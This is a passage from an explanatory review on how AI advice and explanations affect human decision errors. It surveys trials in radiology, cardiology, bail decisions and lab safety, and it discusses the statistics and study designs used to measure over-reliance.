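A tool that is always right about the 600 confident cases contradicts the doctor in 60 of them, so m is 10% and the total is 146 wrong decisions. A tool that repeats the doctor's mistakes never contradicts the doctor, so the total is 140. The second tool leads to fewer wrong decisions even though it is right in 86% of all cases and the first is right in 92%.

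This happens because confident people in the model never change their minds, so contradicting them doesn't help. Some real doctors would correct at least a few of the 60 errors, and correcting seven would be enough to make the first tool better. Still, the example shows why a hospital that replaces its tool with a more accurate one has to measure the doctors' decisions again.

### Treating the person and the tool as independent barriers

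*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) proposes judging an AI tool by how much safer it makes the people who use it. It responds to LabSafety Bench, which tested whether AI models recognise hazards in scientific laboratories and concluded that current models are unsafe for laboratory use because none exceeded 70% accuracy. Radpour argues that even a tool with 70% accuracy can be valuable, because a hazard goes unnoticed only if both the person and the tool miss it, and a language model doesn't get tired or grow used to danger.

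The paper's projections multiply the two miss rates. The last column below adds the range that is possible if the errors are not independent.

| Hazards the person finds | Hazards the tool finds | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 8% | 0% to 20% |
| 80% | 70% | 6% | 0% to 20% |
| 50% (tired, on a night shift) | 70% | 15% | 0% to 30% |

The argument for using the tool is strongest for the tired person. Even if the person's and the tool's errors overlap as much as possible, the share of missed hazards falls from 50% to 30%, as long as the person looks as carefully as before and acts on every correct warning. An alert person who finds 80% of hazards might gain nothing.

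People may not meet these two conditions, and Radpour acknowledges that the benefit depends on whether they act on warnings. Suppose a person who normally finds 80% of hazards starts to rely on a tool that finds 70%. If the person then overlooks half of the hazards the tool misses and dismisses 10% of its correct warnings, together they miss 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 22% of hazards, slightly more than the 20% the person would miss alone.

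Radpour also calls correlated errors from over-reliance the most dangerous situation, but expects the errors to remain largely uncorrelated if the tool only advises. The paper does not measure this correlation. It cites clinical research in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%, which is a large benefit but does not show that the tool's errors were independent of the doctors'. If the tool caused no new errors, then 12/22, or about 55%, of the doctors' errors remained. That could mean that the tool's errors were independent and it was wrong 55% of the time, or that a more accurate tool tended to be wrong about the same patients as the doctors.

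Multiplying the miss rates also leaves out false alarms, which Radpour considers a much smaller problem than missed hazards. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, consider two simple rules for combining the person's judgement with the tool's. One is to act if either raises an alarm, and the other is to act only if both do. Suppose that a doctor is right about 80% of patients and a tool about 85%, whether or not the patient has the condition, and that their errors are independent. The table gives the number of wrong decisions per 1,000 patients:

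| Rule | 2% have the condition | 50% have it | 80% have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Tool alone | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Act if either raises an alarm | 314 | 175 | 88 |
| Act only if both raise an alarm | 36 | 175 | 262 |

Acting when either alarm goes off misses only 3% of patients with the condition, as multiplying the two miss rates predicts, but it wrongly flags 32% of those without it. If the condition is rare, most of the extra errors are false alarms. These may be acceptable if a missed case is disastrous and a false alarm takes a minute of someone's time. But if frequent false alarms lead people to dismiss real warnings, the share of missed cases will rise above 3%.

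Neither rule improves on the tool alone at all three rates. Campagner and colleagues cite a proof that a rule based only on the overall accuracy of the person and the tool generally can't be more accurate than both. To do better, the person and the tool have to correct each other's errors case by case. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found that a tool much more accurate than its users could discourage them from correcting it. They also found that, despite automation bias, a person and a tool could do better together than either alone if their errors were not closely correlated.

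Radpour is therefore right that a tool can be useful even if it is less accurate than the people it helps, but the 6% figure is a projection for favourable conditions. It is most realistic if the person finishes looking for hazards before seeing the tool's warnings. If the person reads the advice and its explanation first, their errors are less likely to be independent of the tool's, because the explanation is meant to influence how they judge the advice.

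## Measuring the error that each layer adds

The worked example in the previous section used invented rates for how often doctors make errors with each combination of advice and explanation. Researchers have to measure these rates, but many studies lack a comparison needed to do so. A hospital that finds fewer errors after introducing a tool can't tell from that alone whether the advice, the explanation or just a second look at the X-ray caused the drop.

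### Five conditions to compare

Researchers can separate the error that each layer adds by comparing decisions on the same cases under five conditions: the person alone, the AI alone, the person with advice, the person with advice and an explanation, and the person with advice and an uninformative explanation. The table continues the worked example, in which the tool is right in 850 of 1,000 cases. The figures for doctors alone and for the uninformative explanation are also invented.

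| Condition | Wrong decisions where the tool is right | Wrong decisions where the tool is wrong | All wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 155 | 45 | 200 |
| AI alone | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Doctor with advice | 42.5 | 75 | 117.5 |
| Doctor with advice and an uninformative explanation | 34 | 84 | 118 |
| Doctor with advice and the real explanation | 37.4 | 79.5 | 116.9 |

The difference in errors between doctors alone and doctors with advice is the effect of the advice. The advice prevents 112.5 errors where the tool is right and adds 30 where the tool is wrong. The difference in errors between doctors with advice and the AI alone shows whether the doctors contribute anything. Here they do, because they correct half of the tool's 150 errors and replace only 42.5 of its right answers with wrong ones.

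Adding the real explanation prevents 5.1 errors where the tool is right and adds 4.5 where it is wrong. These changes combine the effect of what the explanation says with the effect of seeing any explanation at all. Comparing the real explanation with an uninformative one separates the two effects. In this example, the uninformative explanation makes doctors accept more of the tool's advice, both right and wrong, which prevents 8.5 errors where the tool is right and adds 9 where it is wrong. Compared with the uninformative explanation, the real one leads to 4.5 fewer errors where the tool is wrong and 3.4 more where it is right. The content therefore helps doctors catch wrong advice, but seeing an explanation reassures them enough to more than cancel this benefit. A study without the uninformative explanation would show only that explanations make doctors slightly worse at catching the tool's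 errors.

A good uninformative explanation has to look like a real one. A sentence such as "the image resembles earlier images with pneumothorax" takes about as long to read as a real reason but adds nothing to the advice. A random heatmap is less suitable because red patches outside the body could make doctors distrust the tool, which would be the effect of a bad explanation rather than an uninformative one.

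### Splitting results by whether the advice was right

Total accuracy can stay almost the same because opposite effects offset each other, as in this example, and it can rise even when people fail to catch errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) asked people recruited online to answer questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence. People alone were right 28.4% of the time and the model alone 37.7%. When people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, they were right 38.3% of the time.

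People improved mostly by adopting the model's right answers, not by correcting its wrong ones. They gained 17.4 percentage points where the model's suggestions were right and 5.3 points where the suggestions were wrong, and the second gain was not statistically significant. The experiment used general questions rather than high-stakes decisions, and it can't show what the explanations contributed because they arrived together with the answers.

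Some studies can't be split into cases with correct and incorrect advice because they include only one kind. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes an experiment in which all the diagnostic advice was correct, so accepting it more often could only improve accuracy. The experiment didn't test how explanations would affect decisions when the diagnosis was wrong.

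### How much people rely on AI and how well they choose when to

Accuracy alone doesn't show how people used the advice. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes the quantity of reliance (how much advice people accept) from its quality (how well they choose which advice to accept).

In their example, an AI gives advice on 10 yes-or-no decisions and is right on seven. A person who accepts all the advice is right seven times, and a person who overrides all of it is right three times. Someone who accepts the advice in seven cases could be right in all 10, by accepting only the correct advice, or in only four, by accepting all three wrong recommendations and overriding three right ones. Someone who chooses at random which seven recommendations to accept will be right in 5.8 cases on average. Whenever a person accepts seven recommendations,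 the quantity of reliance is the same, so any difference in accuracy comes entirely from its quality, meaning which recommendations the person accepts.

Two explanations can also raise accuracy equally for different reasons. Suppose that without explanations, people accept five of the seven right recommendations and two of the three wrong ones, so they decide six of the 10 cases correctly. One explanation leads them to accept a sixth right recommendation, and another leads them to override a second wrong one. Both raise accuracy to 70%, but the first increases reliance on the AI and the second reduces it. A study would have to report both accuracy and how often people agreed with the AI to show both effects.

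The simplest measure of quality is how much more often people accept right advice than wrong advice. The d′ of signal detection theory also measures how well people tell the two apart, but it depends less on how readily they accept advice in general. Neither measure distinguishes relying on the AI from merely agreeing with it. For example, a radiologist who has already seen a pneumothorax will agree with a correct alert but would have made the same decision without it.

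Researchers can avoid this by asking people for a first decision, then showing the advice and asking for a final one. This sequential design gives two further measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were right at first and the AI is wrong. If the doctors in the worked example never change an answer that the tool agrees with, the results are:

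| Measure | Advice only | Advice and real explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance (155 cases) | 72.6% | 75.9% |
| Relative self-reliance (105 cases) | 71.4% | 67.1% |

The percentages now cover only cases where the doctor and the tool disagree, which are the cases where advice can change the decision.

The sequential design has drawbacks too. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may stick to their first answer because they have committed to it, and that many real decisions don't include a first answer without AI. A concurrent design, which shows the advice from the start, is closer to those decisions. But researchers then don't know what each person would have decided alone and can only compare averages with a separate group.

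These measures have mostly been used with people who are not experts. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance with objective criteria such as these. Twenty had novices as participants, and 20 used a sequential design. Raees and Papangelis also warn against substituting questionnaires about trust, since a person may distrust a tool but have to use it, or trust it highly because it tends to agree with them.

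### How many readings a study needs

Splitting the results leaves few readings in each group. In the worked example, 60 of 1,000 readings pair wrong advice with a good explanation, and doctors accept the advice in 65% of them. If a study measures a share p on n independent readings, its 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

With p = 0.65 and n = 60, the margin is 12 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 53% to 77%. A comparison between two groups is even less certain. If another group of doctors reads the same cases without explanations and accepts the wrong advice 50% of the time, the difference of 15 points has a margin of about 17, so the study can't rule out that the explanations had no effect.

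To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need about 167 such readings in each group, which means roughly 2,800 readings per group in total. Detecting the change in the overall error rate, from 11.75% to 11.69%, would take about 4.5 million readings per group. A trial that finds "no significant difference in accuracy" may therefore provide very little evidence about whether explanations change decisions.

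These calculations assume that every reading is independent, but readings by the same person tend to be alike, because some doctors accept advice more readily than others. Readings of the same X-ray also tend to be alike, because some errors are easier to spot. Suppose that 10 doctors each read the same 100 X-rays, which makes 1,000 readings. The 60 readings with wrong advice and a good explanation then come from only six X-rays. The margin becomes

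1.96 × √{p(1 − p)[1 + (m − 1)r + (k − 1)s]/n}

Here m is the number of these readings per doctor (six), k is the number per X-ray (10), r is the correlation between readings by the same doctor, and s is the correlation between readings of the same X-ray. If r is 0.1 and s is 0.2, the margin grows from 12 to 22 points. With only six X-rays, even the 22-point margin is rough and probably too small.

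Adding X-rays reduces the margin more than adding doctors does. With 100 doctors and the same 100 X-rays, the study would have 600 relevant readings, but the margin would still be about 18 points. With the original 10 doctors and 1,000 X-rays, it would also have 600, and the margin would fall to about 11. Researchers often add people instead, because recruiting people online is easier than collecting cases with a known answer.

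A balanced design can measure the difference between two rates more precisely than either rate alone. If half the doctors see an X-ray with an explanation and half see it without one, the X-ray's difficulty affects both groups, so it largely cancels out of the comparison. If each doctor also reads some X-rays with explanations and some without, the doctor's general willingness to accept advice largely cancels out too.

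### Test sets with more AI errors than practice

Researchers often include more AI errors in a test to better estimate what happens when the AI is wrong. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes a trial with 22 physicians and 16 written cases. In eight of the cases, the AI's list of 10 possible diagnoses left out the correct one. The overall accuracy in such a trial doesn't apply to a tool that errs less often.

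In the worked example, explanations slightly reduce errors in practice, but with the same error rates they would add 12 errors per 1,000 cases in a test set where half the advice is wrong. Researchers can correct for this by weighting the conditional error rates by how often each kind of case occurs in practice, as in the formula for the whole pipeline. If the test set contains an unusual share of misleading explanations, they also have to weight by how often explanations are misleading in practice.

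The correction can still be off, because people may be warier of a tool that is often wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues cite work by Dunning and colleagues in which people tended to over-rely on a highly skilled AI and under-rely on a less skilled one. An experiment with many added errors may therefore underestimate how much doctors on a ward over-rely on the tool. Researchers also have to choose which errors to add, and if they choose obvious ones, doctors will catch a larger share than they would in practice.

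### Trials that isolate the explanation

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran one of the larger trials of AI explanations with clinicians. In the trial, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to McKnight's Senior Living, each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. The Hospitalist reports that 226 were randomly assigned to see explanations and 231 to see only predictions. The explanations were heatmaps on chest X-rays.

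Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The table gives the change from this baseline in percentage points:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Because the heatmaps were assigned at random, the difference between the columns isolates the effect of the explanation. The differences between the rows and the baseline show the overall effect of the AI's help. Heatmaps recovered only about two of the 11 points lost with the biased model. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises this as a failure of explanations to mitigate the harm.

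The result is less definite than that summary suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the benefit of heatmaps with the biased model ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so they could have done slight harm or recovered more than half of the loss. The trial does show that heatmaps are not a dependable safeguard, even in favourable conditions. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. These were revealing explanations, as defined earlier, and should have led clinicians to reject the advice. Jabbour and colleagues did not include an uninformative heatmap, so their trial can't show whether clinicians didn't look at the heatmaps, didn't understand them, or understood them but still found the prediction reassuring.

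A smaller study found little benefit from adding an explanation to a generally useful tool. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The difference between the last two conditions in principle isolates the heatmap's effect, and it was not statistically significant. But the neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in that order, so some of each gain could come from practice or from looking again. The averages over all scans also don't show whether the heatmaps helped neurosurgeons when the AI's prediction was wrong.

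*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) also tested explanations without advice. In the study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assessed 10 past patients for signs of an imminent emergency. They worked without AI, with an AI prediction, with AI annotations on the patient's data, or with both. With every form of help, they did better than without AI when the AI was most correct and worse when it was most misleading.

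The annotations alone could mislead people, so removing the advice and keeping the explanation would not remove the risk. The design separates the two layers more completely than the trial by Jabbour and colleagues. But it included only 10 patients, so the size of each effect depends heavily on which patients the researchers chose, however many students took part. Most participants were also still in training.

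In the experiments described in the section on accepting and rejecting advice, Kayser and colleagues isolated the effect of the explanation by using the same network for all the advice. Spitzer and colleagues isolated it only partly, because GPT-4's diagnoses changed along with its explanations. Their groups were also small, with 23 to 30 radiologists each.

### Trials that show the effect of advice

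*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that produced the best-known figures on overreliance in radiology. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image is. They thought an AI was suggesting a category, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

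| Radiologists' experience | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment varied whether the advice was right but not whether it came with an explanation, so it shows only the effect of advice. It also compares right suggestions with wrong ones, not with no suggestion, so part of the 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists could be the help they got from right suggestions. Sánchez adds that wrong suggestions were far more common than in systems in clinical use and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The experiment still gives strong evidence that experience reduces overreliance but doesn't remove it.

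An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, 10 British breast-screening readers each interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the examinations where the AI had missed a cancer, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Because this study compares AI with no AI, the 32-point loss directly estimates the harm from missed prompts, though it comes from few readers and a test set with extra errors. An explanation attached only to alarms can't help in these cases, because the tool gives no alarm.

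Other trials tested AI help as a whole and found a benefit. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, an experimental medical system that Google built on the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash. Nine general cardiologists assessed 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease, using reports and raw test data. Two of them assessed each patient, and one of the two, chosen at random, could read AMIE's assessment and ask it questions. A subspecialist in inherited heart disease then judged both cardiologists' assessments without knowing which one had used AMIE.

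The subspecialists found clinically significant errors in 14 of 107 assessments made with AMIE (13.1%) and 26 of 107 made without it (24.3%). Important content was missing from 17.8% of assessments with AMIE and 37.4% of those without it. The subspecialists preferred the assessment with AMIE for 46.7% of patients and the one without it for 32.7%, and rated the rest as ties. The gains came mainly from better plans for further tests and treatment. Neither group was clearly better for triage or diagnosis.

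These results show that an AI package can reduce errors in difficult cases, but not which part of it did so, because the cardiologists received AMIE's advice, its reasons and the chance to question it together. The study also had no group of assessments by AMIE alone, so a reader can't tell whether the cardiologists improved on it or whether it would have done better without them. The confidence intervals account for the choice of patients but not of cardiologists. There were only nine cardiologists, so a few unusually careful or careless ones could have affected the results considerably.

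O'Sullivan and colleagues also did not report errors separately for right and wrong advice. The cardiologists reported a clinically significant hallucination (a statement the model had made up) for seven patients, or 6.5% of cases. This is too few to estimate how often wrong advice led to a wrong assessment. The count also leaves out hallucinations the cardiologists missed, which would be more likely to cause errors.

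*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a similar benefit. Physicians included the right diagnosis among their top three in an estimated 62.3% of consultations without AI and 74.6% with it, a gain of 12.3 percentage points (interval 2.7 to 22.6). Again, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of anything shown with it.

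### When the AI does better alone

Trials that also test the AI alone can be less encouraging. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also describes, 50 physicians worked through up to six complex written cases with their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Their median scores for diagnostic reasoning were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the interval for the difference ran from −4 to 8 points. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians who could use it gained little from a tool that scored higher than they did.

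In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap between how well chatbots did alone and how well members of the public did with them. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to identify the condition and decide what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they liked. Across 10 scenarios, the chatbots alone identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but people who used them did so less than 34.5% of the time. The chatbots alone chose the right kind of care 56.3% of the time, and people who used them did so less than 44.2% of the time. People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either question.

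Some of the gap may come from people receiving worse advice, rather than from their rejecting good advice. Bean and colleagues gave the chatbots the full scenario when testing them alone, but participants chose what to type and could leave out an important symptom. With an X-ray tool, the AI-alone condition shows the quality of the advice the doctor will see, but with a chatbot, researchers also have to grade the answers people received before they can divide the errors between the AI and the person. The control group could search the internet, so the comparison shows the value of a chatbot over other sources rather than over no source.

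Judges' decisions can also hide the truth about a case. If a judge demands cash bail and the person stays in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have missed a court date or committed a new crime if released. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, using a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. For each arrested person, the trial randomized whether the judge received a report with risk scores and a bail recommendation. The scores came from the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that predicts these outcomes.

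If cases are randomly assigned to judges with or without the report, researchers can estimate the difference in error rates between the two groups without knowing either rate exactly. Both groups of cases should contain about the same share of people who would have caused no trouble if released. So if judges with the report release 10 more of these people per 1,000 cases, they must also have detained about 10 fewer of them unnecessarily.

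Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the report did not significantly improve the accuracy of judges' decisions to impose cash bail. Following the algorithm's recommendations without a judge would generally have been less accurate, so the people were better than the tool, unlike in the chatbot results. The trial compared the whole report with no report, so it shows the effect of advice but not whether a better explanation of the scores would have helped. It also measured accuracy only by what happened after release, though judges may have other legitimate reasons for a decision.

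### Pooling the studies

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared these conditions using Hedges' g, the difference between two conditions in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23).

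The second result depended strongly on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
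| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who couldn't spot fake reviews had little basis for judging whether the AI was right. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a separate meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, by Liu and colleagues, in which AI generally helped clinicians, but clinicians using AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected.

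In the 2024 analysis, the presence of an explanation made no significant difference. Its successor, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and is much larger, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). However, the gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation.

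Neither meta-analysis isolates the effect of the explanation, because both compare experiments that had explanations with experiments that did not, and these may also differ in the task, the participants or the quality of the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues call the 2026 finding exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they tested. The gain over people working alone can also rise even if people catch no more of the AI's errors.

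The 2026 figures have further limits. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI alone, so the comparison with the better of the person or the AI alone rests on 54 experiments. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI model agreed with 90% of the decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83% of the decisions about full papers. It found no wrong numbers in its own sample of 30 papers, but two AI models can make the same mistakes. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger benefits over people alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

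The effect of explanations may depend on whether people find out when they were wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) went back to the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and recorded whether participants learned the right answer after each case. When people had explanations but no such feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, 148 results). When they had both, they tended to do better (g = 0.30, 24 results), though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

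A plausible reason is that feedback lets people learn which explanations tend to accompany wrong advice. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback, so people had little chance to learn this. But none of the 74 papers varied feedback within an experiment, so the pattern could come from other differences between the studies. Doctors and judges rarely get prompt feedback on every case.

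## Reducing the error that each layer adds

A hospital that wants fewer wrong decisions can change the model, the explanation, or when the doctor sees them. Each change addresses one kind of failure but can cause another.

### Using a model that people can read

To avoid unfaithful explanations, Rudin proposes replacing the black box and its separate explanation with one interpretable model, such as a short list of rules. The model is then its own explanation, so nobody has to troubleshoot two models. A judge can also see what the model leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current crime, and knows to consider it separately.

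Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate on data with meaningful columns, such as health or criminal records. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms her team tried on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. Readable models helped the team find problems in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. She accepts that deep learning is much more accurate on images, but thinks developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy.

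Even a small loss of accuracy can lead to more wrong decisions. In the worked example, doctors without explanations make the wrong decision in 50% of cases when the advice is wrong and 5% when it is right. A readable model that is one percentage point less accurate gives wrong advice in 10 more cases per 1,000, which adds about 4.5 wrong decisions. To make up for this, its clarity would have to prevent at least as many.

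Models also become harder to read as they become more flexible. In the post on explainable AI cited earlier, the blogger Jessica summarises a talk by Ulrike Luxburg about generalised additive models. These models have a separate curve for each input, and the curves are readable until the developer includes interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on another. With 20 inputs there are 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three, which is too many charts for anyone to take in.

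People can also misread a readable model. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, data scientists misunderstood the charts of an additive model, and in the experiment by Xuan and colleagues, members of the public struggled with an exact decision tree or formula. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) cites two studies in which readable models made no significant difference to people's decisions compared with post-hoc explanations. There is therefore a stronger case for using readable models to find faults in a tool before anyone uses it than to help a doctor with one patient.

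### Leaving the explanation out

If explanations persuade people to accept wrong advice, the simplest remedy is to show the advice alone, which is how the physicians in the dermatology study did best. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with visual puzzles in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern. The 27 participants answered each puzzle first on their own, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing a heatmap or a written explanation.

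| Stage | Right answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The explanation made people more confident but no more accurate. In a second experiment with 100 people, neither heatmaps nor written explanations significantly improved accuracy over the AI's answer alone.

The third experiment shows that leaving out the explanation can make people less accurate. Eighty people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with advice from ChatGPT-5 that was right on six of the 10 questions. Those who saw only its answers were right 48.5% of the time, and those who also saw its written explanations were right 72.5% of the time. The explanations raised agreement with right advice from 62.5% to 89.2% and the share of wrong advice that people corrected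 from 27.5% to 47.5%. Because both rates rose, the explanations did more than make people agree with the AI more often. However, the groups had only 20 people each, and each person saw only four wrong answers.

### Explanations that make the answer easy to check

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help with some tasks and not others because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In their account, it helps most when checking the answer takes less effort than solving the problem from scratch. Suppose an AI claims that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze or trust the claim. If the AI draws its route, the person can check whether the route crosses a wall.

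The check can only prove that a maze has a way out, because a route that crosses a wall doesn't rule out another route. A small change to the question can also make the explanation useless. If a maze has three exits and the AI claims that one is the nearest, a route to that exit doesn't show that the other two are farther away. Fok and Weld suggest that the AI would have to draw the shortest route to each exit.

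By this standard, faithfulness matters little for a single decision. An explanation unrelated to how the AI found its answer is still useful if it lets the person confirm the answer. A faithful list of weighted factors describes how the model reached its score, but the doctor can't use it to tell whether the patient has sepsis. Even if a factor looks absurd, the advice may be right, so the doctor still has to work out the answer.

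Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the answer. In all five cases where it did, people with AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also did so without explanations. The results were already published when Fok and Weld sorted them, so the categories may partly reflect the outcomes. They classed written rationales for logic questions as explanations that do not allow verification, yet such rationales helped most in the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, so it may be hard to tell in advance which explanations people can check.

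Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, used mazes of three levels of difficulty to test whether explanations reduce overreliance on AI. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), turn-by-turn directions did not reduce overreliance at any level, because checking them was as much work as solving the maze. A coloured line showing where the AI's route hit a barrier did reduce it, most of all in the hardest mazes, but no explanation made a difference in the easy ones. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn a bonus for right ones.

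The maze experiments show that people will use an easy check, but they don't show how to provide one for a patient. A program that can change the colour of the line marking a route where it hits a wall could also reject the route itself, without a person checking it. Hospitals need a person to check a diagnosis because no program can mark where it goes wrong.

How quick a check has to be depends on the tool's accuracy. Suppose that a question has many possible answers, that solving it takes time T and checking the AI's answer takes time t, and that the check always gives the right result. If the AI is right in a share a of cases, the person needs t + (1 − a)T on average, which is less than T only when

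t < aT

For a diagnosis that takes 10 minutes, checking the tool's answer saves time if the check takes less than 8.5 minutes with a tool that is right 85% of the time, or less than 3 minutes with one that is right 30% of the time.

For written answers, the source may be the most useful thing to show. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares passages retrieved from a document with explanations by a language model as aids for people checking AI answers against that document. Both made checking faster without making it less accurate, but the explanations increased people's reliance on the AI, while the passages reduced it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which explanations alone raised reliance on both right and wrong answers, while cited sources were associated with less overreliance. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) concludes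 that rewriting a justification makes errors easier to spot only if the new version includes suitable outside information.

This remedy can fail when a source looks like proof but doesn't support the claim. In many decisions, there is also nothing to check. A radiologist can look for a fracture where the tool has drawn a box, but a judge can't verify a prediction that a defendant will commit another crime, because the outcome is still in the future and partly depends on chance.

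### Showing how the tool did on similar cases

When nobody can check an AI tool's answer, a record of its past performance can still show where it tends to fail. A single accuracy figure doesn't show which cases need a second look. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested a more detailed record with 272 Americans, who judged from a table of personal details whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right 80% of the time. The researchers trained a decision tree to predict when the AI would be wrong. Each branch ended in a group of similar people, and the display showed the AI's accuracy for the current person's group.

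| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction, and a statement that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. The record on similar cases was no better than the AI's own confidence score, which is easier to provide.

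Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's errors so that half had a suitably low figure beside them and half had a misleadingly high one. The next table compares the odds of accepting advice with the odds when people saw only the prediction.

| Advice | With confidence | With accuracy for similar people |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 2.1 times | 2.2 times |
| Wrong, with a low figure | 0.6 times | 0.55 times |
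| Wrong, with a high figure | 2.8 times | 1.9 times |

Both displays helped people reject wrong advice when the figure was low, and made them more likely to accept it when the figure was high. In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) recommend the record on similar cases to designers of medical tools, citing a study of 272 participants that appears to be the same one. They describe the record as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident, but in the 2025 results it nearly doubled the odds of accepting wrong advice in those cases, compared with showing the prediction alone. It did less harm than the confidence score, but the difference was not statistically significant.

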